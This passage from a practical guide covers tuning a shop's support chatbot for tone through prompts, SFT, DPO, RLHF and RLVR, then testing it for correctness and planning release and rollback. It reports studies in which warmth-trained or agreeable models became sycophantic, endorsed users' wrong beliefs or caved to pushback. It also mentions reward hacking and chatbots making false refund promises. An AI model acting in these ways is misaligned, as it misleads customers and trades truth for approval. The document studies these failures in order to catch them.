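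OpenAI isn't consistent about which method suits which task. *Model optimization*, another of its guides for developers, lists tone only under DPO. The June 2025 guide also recommends DPO for improving the quality of code, much of which a program can test, and advises developers to start with SFT on some of the preferred replies before applying DPO.

### How recent models learned their style

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show more overlap between the methods than the rule suggests. Olmo 3 Instruct's developers used DPO partly to encourage concise replies, but the preference pairs came from AI models. An AI judge labeled some pairs, and others relied on a simpler method that *TurnWise* (2026) describes in its own additions to the Olmo data. A stronger model wrote the chosen reply and a weaker one wrote the rejected reply. The pairings were GPT-4.1 with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and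 a large Qwen model with a tiny one. This method labels the stronger model's reply as better without comparing the two.

That is a cheap way to improve a model in general, but it's less useful for a house style. The stronger model's reply to Ruth may be more accurate, longer and more polite at once, and none of these differences reflects what the shop's customers like.

*Olmo 3* reports scores after each stage. The chat scores are from AlpacaEval 2 and are adjusted for length. The larger model is a later version, Olmo 3.1.

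| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 7B, MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| 32B, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B, MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |

DPO produced nearly two-thirds of the gain on MATH at both sizes, even though mathematics is the standard example of a task for RLVR. In Tülu 3, by contrast, the MATH score fell during DPO. The choice of pairs may explain some of the difference. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 data, lists at least 27,000 pairs from mathematics datasets, compared with 30,248 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Reinforcement learning still did more on harder problems. On the AIME 2025 competition, the 32B model's score rose from 8.2 to 23.3 during DPO and then to 57.9 during reinforcement learning.

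The chat scores fell during reinforcement learning, by 10 points for the larger model, even though about 29% of the prompts were general chat, with an AI judge scoring the replies. The judge may have favored different qualities than AlpacaEval does, or training on the other tasks may have made the model worse at chat, but we can't tell which from the scores.

Leaving chat out of the training might have given a worse result. When the Olmo team trained a 7B reasoning model only on instructions that a program could check, its chat score fell as its score for following instructions rose. When they trained it on a mixture of tasks, it followed instructions about as well and kept its high chat score. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on many tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in separate stages. So if the shop uses RLVR to enforce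 its word limit, it should include messages scored for tone in the same run and check the tone again afterwards.

The Olmo team also dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model and reports that this didn't cause over-optimisation. The shop should be more cautious about dropping it, because verifiers scored about 71% of Olmo's prompts, whereas a reward for tone depends entirely on a learned judgement that training can exploit.

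NVIDIA still trains its models on human preferences, but through a reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two replies before scoring and ranking them. The reward model's training data includes votes from Chatbot Arena users, a preference dataset called HelpSteer3 and synthetic safety examples. Like the judge in Writing-Zero, it is rewarded for matching the judgements recorded in its data. NVIDIA's developers say such models generalise better than ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models and reduce reward hacking.

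*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model of this kind in a separate RLHF stage. The model compares every pair of replies that the chatbot writes to a prompt, so four replies need six comparisons. The developers then adjust the scores for length and give a bonus for conciseness, but only to replies that are good enough. An explicit rule for brevity is probably safer than relying on human votes, which often favour longer replies.

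As the rule predicts, RLVR handles most of what verifiers can score. The rule is less accurate about style, because developers also shape style with AI-made pairs and AI judges. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of post-training, so rubrics are no longer unusual. But the developers of these general-purpose models weren't trying to match one shop's tone.

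### When a prompt, examples or a setting are enough

A support team usually starts with a model that has already had all this training. It can write B if asked, so the simplest option is to ask. The shop would begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions telling the model to acknowledge the customer's disappointment, state the rule in one sentence, offer what the shop can do, and never hint at an exception. The prompt should also include the policy and the purchase date, because instructions about tone don't supply those facts.

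Some of the problems OpenAI uses to illustrate DPO can be fixed by changing the prompt alone. In one pair from its June 2025 guide, the rejected reply to a question about product reviews is "Yo, just leave some quick stars or whatever, it's chill!" A current model would rarely write that to a customer unless the prompt called for it. A team whose chatbot has a problem this obvious should rewrite the prompt before paying for labels.

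If staff can recognise the house tone in their own past replies but struggle to describe it, they can add a few of those replies to the prompt as examples. *Model optimization* recommends this and says that prompting may be all a developer needs. But the model processes the examples again with every message, so ten examples of 100 tokens each would add 50 million tokens a month for a shop that gets 50,000 messages. The guide's reasons to fine-tune include shortening prompts, using more examples than a prompt can hold, and getting a smaller, cheaper model to do the job.

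SFT is enough when staff can write the replies they want and a prompt alone doesn't keep the model to that tone. Writing replies takes more effort than comparing them, but this matters less in customer support than it would for essays, because B is only about 30 words long. If a staff member needs five minutes to write a good reply, 200 replies take about 17 hours. At 79 seconds per comparison, as in Broukhim and colleagues' study, labellers could make about 760 comparisons in that time, enough to put three labels on each of 250 pairs. It isn't obvious that the 250 labelled pairs would be more useful than the 200 written replies.

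Liu and colleagues also object that a model trained with SFT on fixed demonstrations doesn't adapt when preferences change. DPO on a stored set of pairs has the same weakness. A prompt is easier to change than a model trained either way, which is useful to a shop whose managers revise the tone guide every year.

Disagreement between customers calls for a different remedy. If the 25 people in 100 who preferred A always like short replies, training on everyone's labels still gives them B. The shop could instead let customers choose between "brief" and "friendly", each with its own system prompt. If one in five of the people who like short replies used the setting, 80 customers in 100 would get the style they prefer, up from 75. A setting suits a service that people use often, since most customers who write once a year will never look for it. It wouldn't help people who choose differently from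 one day to the next.

The shop can also use preference labels without training on them. Customers could compare replies from two versions of the prompt, and the shop would keep the version they prefer. One label on each of 100 pairs would cost about $26. If customers prefer the new prompt's reply in 60 pairs, the 95% interval for the preference rate is about 50.4% to 69.6%, so the new prompt is probably better, though perhaps only slightly.

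Preference training is still the best tool when people reliably prefer one reply but can't explain why well enough for a prompt or rubric, and the model doesn't learn the difference from examples. It can also help when a model keeps reverting to an unwanted behavior, because preference pairs show what to avoid as well as what to copy. Both situations are probably less common now than when models followed instructions poorly.

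### Where teams can still use DPO and RLHF

OpenAI gave much the same reason for closing its fine-tuning service. It told developers by email that newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, and in NeuralTrust, *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?*). It added that prompting was now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses required fine-tuning.

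The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a company justifying the end of a product. Following a format is also easier than keeping a tone. In a forum thread called *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who used a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters objected that a prompt and retrieved documents weren't enough for a consistent personality. That is one person's experience with an older model, so it doesn't show that the newest ones would fail too. Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, a consultant, who thinks fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and is too risky compared with the alternatives.

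OpenAI is closing the service in steps:

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never used fine-tuning |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else on the self-serve platform |

Tuned models work only until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. OpenAI lists three models for DPO. According to its DPO guide, GPT-4.1 nano and its tuned versions had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini follow on 14 January 2027. A chatbot tuned on the last possible day would answer customers for about eight days, unless the shop could arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says is possible in some cases. A new DPO project with OpenAI therefore makes no sense, even for an existing customer.

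Microsoft has offered DPO on OpenAI's models through its cloud. Its training exercise *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide* uses DPO on GPT-4.1 mini to correct the tone of an assistant that recommends trails. Microsoft's 2025 documentation listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as supporting DPO, which teams could also run after SFT. These models are all old now, so a team should check Microsoft's retirement dates before collecting data. Sawers reported in May 2026 that companies could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but managed fine-tuning doesn't necessarily include DPO.

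Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a safer basis for preference training because no supplier can withdraw the team's copy. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* page describes managed SFT and DPO jobs for such models, as well as a service where customers write their own training loop for SFT or reinforcement learning and Together runs the hardware. The team could use that service for RLHF, but would need someone who could build the loop and the reward model.

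Tinker, another hosted service, can handle large models. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes using it for reinforcement learning on a model with 120 billion parameters, training only a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter. The tasks involved software, tools, charts and documents, so the results are weak evidence about tone, but they show that outside teams can run this kind of training on rented hardware.

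A team with its own hardware can use free tools such as open-instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used open-instruct's scripts for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on OLMo 2 models. A team that uses these tools still has to keep its trained model running and replace it when better models appear.

### A decision table for a support team

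A team can work through these questions in order. The label counts are rough, and the right number depends on how subtle the difference in tone is.

| Question | Answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can you write the wanted reply? | Yes | Put a few examples in the prompt, and try SFT if the tone doesn't hold |
| | No, but you can recognise it | Collect drafts and ask people to choose between them |
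| Can you state the criteria? | Yes | Put them in the prompt, check what you can with a program, and try an AI judge for the rest |
| | No | Rely on examples or preference labels |
| Do readers agree? | Yes | Use one tone for everyone |
| | No, but each reader is consistent | Offer a setting |
| | No, and readers waver | Don't train on that difference |
| How many labels can you afford? | A few hundred | Use them to choose between prompts |
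| | A few thousand | Use DPO, after SFT on some of the chosen replies |
| | Tens of thousands, or new labels every few months | Consider RLHF |

One of the first rows of the table applies to Ruth's late refund request. The shop's staff can write B, the manager can state most of what makes it good, and a program can compare the purchase date with the policy. The shop should therefore give the chatbot the date, the policy and B as an example, and use its first few hundred labels to compare prompts. Training on preferences would add expense, and the experiments with refusals suggest it could also make late refunds more likely.

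Other messages might justify DPO. Suppose a customer writes for the fourth time about a lost exchange. Staff try several replies but can't agree on a rule, because another apology sounds empty and leaving it out sounds cold. If customers still choose the same draft four times in five, their labels reflect a preference that the staff couldn't put into a prompt. The shop could collect 1,000 pairs of replies from conversations like this one, make sure both replies in each pair state the same facts, and buy three labels per pair for about $790. It could then try DPO on an open-weight model.

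RLHF would be worth the extra work only if the chatbot's new replies kept having faults that the stored pairs didn't cover. At the same rate, three labels on each of 10,000 pairs would cost about $7,900, and the shop would need more labels as the replies changed. A company that handles millions of conversations might find that cheap, but a jacket shop can probably fix most of the remaining faults by editing the prompt.

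## Testing the tuned chatbot for tone and for correctness

After editing the prompt, using SFT or training on preferences, the shop has to decide whether to release the new version of the chatbot. Suppose customers compare replies from the old and new versions and prefer the new one's 58% of the time. The new version may be kinder, or it may just promise more refunds, since 60 of 100 people in the invented votes preferred the false promise in C to the honest refusal in B. The shop therefore needs two tests, one in which customers judge the tone and another in which a program or staff member checks each reply against the facts.

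### Warmth training and factual errors

The best evidence that a change of tone can damage correctness comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a study in *Nature*. The researchers took 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten replies. The smallest had 8 billion parameters and the largest was GPT-4o.

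They then asked the original and warm versions 1,625 questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Each question came in several forms, some with a remark about the user's mood and some with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. This gave 439,792 scored responses. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made than the originals. The rows come from separate regressions, so small differences between them mean little.

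| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

This harm arose without preference labels, so the shop can't rule it out by auditing its labels or by avoiding DPO and RLHF. Rewriting the prompt isn't entirely safe either. When Ibrahim and colleagues put the same warmth instructions in three models' system prompts, accuracy often fell, though by less and not as consistently.

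Reports of the study often confuse percentages with percentage points. In Oxford's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", but the paper's abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. If a model is right 80% of the time, a 30-point fall reduces its accuracy to 50%, while a 30% fall reduces it to 56%. The abstract's range is also higher than the paper's averages. On the questions alone, errors rose by 7.43 points overall and by less than 10 points on each of the four sets. The average relative increase in errors was 60%, which is much larger because the original models made few errors on some sets.

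Ibrahim and colleagues also trained the three largest models on cold rewrites of the same replies to check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm versions wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect of warm training to 6.99 points.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth explains the loss of accuracy. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on warm rewrites and, separately, on the original replies. On the three question sets that both studies scored for plain accuracy, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points after warm training and 6.3 points after training on the original replies. They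 conclude that most of the damage came from training on conversations unlike the test questions.

Both teams may be right about the models they tested. All the cold versions in *Nature* were large models, and only the smallest model there also lost general knowledge, by 8.6 points. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning, while larger ones lose it mainly when the training makes them warmer. Training the large models on the original replies would be a good way to test this.

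Shi and colleagues' results don't entirely rule out harm from warmth. When they used training data closer to the tests, making every reply warm lowered all three models' scores on an honesty test by 9 to 23 points. Varying the tone by task lowered two of the scores by 6 to 8 points and raised the third by 20. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Their prompt experiment is more directly useful to the shop. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.2% of trivia questions correctly with a plain prompt and 62.0% when told to be warm throughout. Of the eight prompts they tried, the one that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts had the best trivia score. The shop's system prompt already separates feelings from facts in much the same way.

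The shop has to test the chatbot for damage whatever the cause, although the cause affects how the shop should repair it. Standard benchmarks are a poor test for this damage. In the *Nature* study, all five models made more errors on the main questions, but four of them hardly changed in their scores on general knowledge and mathematics.

### Comparing tone

To test tone, the shop has both versions answer customer messages that it kept out of training. A panel of past customers then compares the replies on the same form as before, without knowing which version wrote each one.

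Staff should first check the chatbot's test replies for correctness, then calculate the tone result only from pairs in which both replies are correct. They edited the training pairs until the facts matched, but they should not edit the test replies, because the shop wants to know how the chatbot writes on its own.

Dropping the pairs won by false promises can change the conclusion. Suppose the new version wins 232 of 400 pairs (58%), but 28 of those wins come from replies that make false promises. Without them it wins 204 of 372 (55%), and the 95% interval runs from just under 50% to 60%. The apparent improvement in tone might then only reflect raters' preference for good news. The shop should also report how many pairs it dropped, because a version that is pleasant only when it happens to be right isn't ready for customers.

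### Messages that test correctness

A random sample of customer messages would be mostly easy ones, such as questions about opening hours, so the shop should add messages that a friendlier chatbot is likely to get wrong.

| Kind of message | Example | The mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is unwelcome | Ruth asks for a refund on day 35 | Promising or hinting at a refund |
| The right answer is welcome | A customer asks on day 20 | Refusing everyone |
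| The customer is wrong about a fact | Ruth says she bought the jacket three weeks ago | Going along with her |
| A fact is missing | There is no order number | Guessing instead of asking |
| The customer is upset | Ruth adds that she needed the jacket for a funeral | Bending the policy out of sympathy |
| The customer keeps pushing | Ruth asks five times and says a colleague agreed | Giving in |

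It is best to write the upset messages by adding a sentence to copies of the calm ones, since any change in the error rate then comes from that sentence. The shop should put the sentence before the request in half the copies and after it in the others. In one of the small models Shi and colleagues tested, an emotional remark lowered accuracy by 6.9 points when it came after a mathematics question and by 3.1 points when it came before.

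The chatbot needs a separate test for customers who keep disputing its answers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had a simulated user repeatedly challenge GPT-5.4-mini's answers to questions about common misconceptions. With no special instructions, the model's accuracy was 59.6%. Accuracy was 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy first and change an answer only for new evidence or a valid reason, and 8.7% with instructions to agree. The shop's prompt could include a similar rule, with the order record as the evidence.

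A fixed script isn't ideal for testing long conversations because its messages don't change with the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who respond to the model, and OpenAI scores every model reply instead of only the last. Scoring every reply matters for promises because one is enough to cause trouble. If each reply has a 1% chance of promising a refund, a conversation with ten replies has nearly a 10% chance of containing a promise (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

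A program can look up whether each customer was entitled to a refund, but staff have to decide whether "I'll see what I can do" is a promise. If an AI judge sorts the replies first, staff should also read a random sample of those it passes.

### How many replies the tests need

The tone test can be fairly small. For a 58% win rate over 400 prompts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 0.048

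or about 5 points. The interval runs from 53% to 63%, so customers probably do prefer the new version.

Errors are rarer, and a small rise matters more. Suppose the old version gets 5% of replies wrong and the new one 7%. That is 2 points more, but also 40% more errors. To have 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise of this size, the shop needs the following number of replies from each version:

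n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

With only the 400 replies from the tone test, we would expect about 20 errors from the old version and 28 from the new. That is a difference of 2 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the result would be compatible with no change. The test would detect the rise only about 22% of the time. A team that ran both tests on those 400 prompts would probably see the better tone and miss the increase in errors.

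Testing both versions on the same messages can reduce the number of messages needed. Ibrahim and colleagues did this and analysed the results with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. Suppose both versions fail on the same 4% of messages, only the new one fails on another 3%, and only the old one fails on another 1%. The error rates are still 7% and 5%, but about 780 messages would now be enough. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, using the same messages wouldn't help and the shop would still need about 2,200.

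Sampling many replies to a few messages gives less information than sampling one reply to each of many messages, because a chatbot tends to repeat the same mistake on a hard message. If errors in the m replies to each message have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of replies divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 11 replies to each of 200 messages and ρ = 0.3, the 2,200 replies are equivalent to 550 independent ones. Similarly, the *Nature* study's 439,792 responses come from 1,625 questions, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of responses to different questions would be.

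A test can fail to detect a rise in errors without ruling one out. If each version gets 5% of 400 replies wrong, their true error rates could still differ by 3 percentage points in either direction. With 2,200 replies per version, the margin is 1.3 points, so the shop can rule out a rise of 2 points.

A chatbot with a perfect score on the hard messages may still make false promises. If it makes none in n independent replies, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n. So if it makes none in 300 replies to late refund requests, its true rate could still be 1%, which would mean ten false promises a month for a shop that gets 1,000 such requests a month.

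### What customer outcomes can add

Once customers are using the new version, the shop can see how they respond, but a false promise affects the usual measures in different ways and at different times.

| Measure | What it mostly reflects | When it arrives | Effect of a false promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | How the customer felt about the conversation and the answer | Minutes later | Likely to rise |
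| Repeat contact | Whether the problem stayed solved | Days or weeks later | Rises when the money doesn't arrive |
| Escalation to staff | Whether the customer or the chatbot gave up | Often in the same conversation | Falls at first, then rises |

All three have other causes too. Repeat contacts fall if customers give up on the shop, and escalations fall if the chatbot hides the option to escalate. A high escalation rate may be a good sign if the chatbot is passing on questions it can't answer.

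Naveed and Fain's user studies show how far satisfaction can diverge from accuracy. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini and another 198 use it for feedback on emails. Each person got one of four versions, which differed only in their system prompts. People rated the version with the accuracy-first prompt as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, including one that had been only 8.7% accurate under pressure. The accuracy-first prompt also told the model to point out flaws in the user's reasoning, so people may have disliked its bluntness more than its accuracy. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

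The participants were paid and had nothing at stake, so the online experiment can't show what customers do when a refund fails to arrive. The shop can find out by randomly assigning incoming customers to the old or new version of the chatbot and following them for a month or two. The comparison should include every assigned customer, since those who fill in the rating form may be unusually pleased or angry.

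Such a trial needs a lot of customers, because a few false promises barely change the overall results. If 20% of customers normally write again, and 90% do after a false promise, a new version that makes false promises in 2% of conversations would have an overall repeat rate of 21.4%. Detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 13,000 conversations with each version. Checking 300 replies to late refund requests would take much less work and would reveal the problem before any customer received a false promise. So outcomes are better for finding out whether a kinder tone matters to the business than for catching errors.

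### OpenAI's change of tone in March 2026

With GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone after complaints. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (3 March 2026), the company admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, could sound "cringe". It could be overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings, with phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." OpenAI had already adjusted the older model's tone on 10 February, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

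OpenAI illustrated the new tone with pairs of old and new replies but didn't report how often users preferred it. In one pair, someone asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. OpenAI praises the new reply for dropping the opening "you're not broken, and it's not just you". But the new reply's first sentence still says the trouble usually isn't "because there's something wrong with them". The new wording is calmer, though one pair is weak evidence of a general improvement.

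OpenAI tested accuracy separately from tone, as the shop should. It reports 26.8% fewer hallucinations (invented or false statements) with web search and 19.7% fewer without, on questions in fields such as medicine and law. These are relative reductions, and the post doesn't give the underlying rates, so we can't tell how many errors remain.

The system card also reports that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on OpenAI's tests for sexual content and self-harm. Its score on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, fell from 55.4% to 54.1%, a drop of 1.3 percentage points that the card lists as "-1.3%". The update changed more than tone, so these losses can't be attributed to tone alone.

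When OpenAI tried the model on live users, it didn't see more undesirable replies about self-harm. It released the model despite the failed test on hard messages, and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results disagreed. Live traffic may contain too few dangerous conversations to reveal a small rise, so the shop shouldn't dismiss a failed test on hard messages because a live trial found no problem. With GPT-4o, OpenAI let favourable live results outweigh testers' doubts, which is another reason for caution.

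OpenAI also said it would keep monitoring feedback on tone, and that replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean could still sound stilted. A shop that serves customers in several languages should test tone in each. OpenAI worked on tone again within months. Its *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a more natural conversational tone on 5 May, and The Decoder later reported another update to make that model's replies easier to read.

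### Rules for release, retraining and rollback

The shop should write its rules before it sees any results, because a 58% win rate makes it tempting to excuse a few extra errors. It can base the error limit on what mistakes cost. With 1,000 late refund requests a month and jackets at $80, a 2-point rise in false promises could cost $1,600 a month if the shop honoured them all. A reasonable set of conditions for release would be:

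1. Among pairs where both replies are correct, the whole 95% interval for the new version's tone win rate is above 50%.
2. The upper end of the interval for the rise in errors is below 2 points.
3. The new version makes no false promises in at least 300 late refund conversations, including upset and persistent customers.

A version that passes should at first go to perhaps one customer in ten, for long enough that customers would have complained about a missing refund. During that time, a program can hold any reply that mentions a refund for an ineligible order until a staff member has read it. Staff should also read a weekly sample of the other replies.

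If the tone improves but errors rise, the shop should first look at which messages the chatbot answered incorrectly. If the chatbot lacked a policy fact, the shop can add it to the prompt. If the errors occur with many upset or persistent customers, the shop can add examples of warm, correct refusals and train again. It then has to repeat both tests, because fixing one quality can damage the other. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that adjusting a model's internal activations to reduce sycophancy also made the model less warm. Each round should also include some new messages, or the shop will gradually tune the chatbot to its own test.

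A new tone guide or steady complaints about tone would be a good reason to consider retraining. When the underlying model changes, the chatbot needs both the tone test and the correctness test again, even if the shop has changed nothing itself.

The shop should require less evidence to roll back a version than to release one. One confirmed false promise that the old version wouldn't have made is enough to switch back the same day, but if satisfaction dips, the shop can wait for more data. The shop can switch back only while the old version is still available, and a supplier may limit how long that is. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2 Instant available to paying ChatGPT users for three months, until 3 June 2026. The shop should save each version's prompt and settings, and record which version wrote every reply. Switching back doesn't withdraw promises already made, so staff will need that record to find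 Ruth and anyone else still waiting for money.
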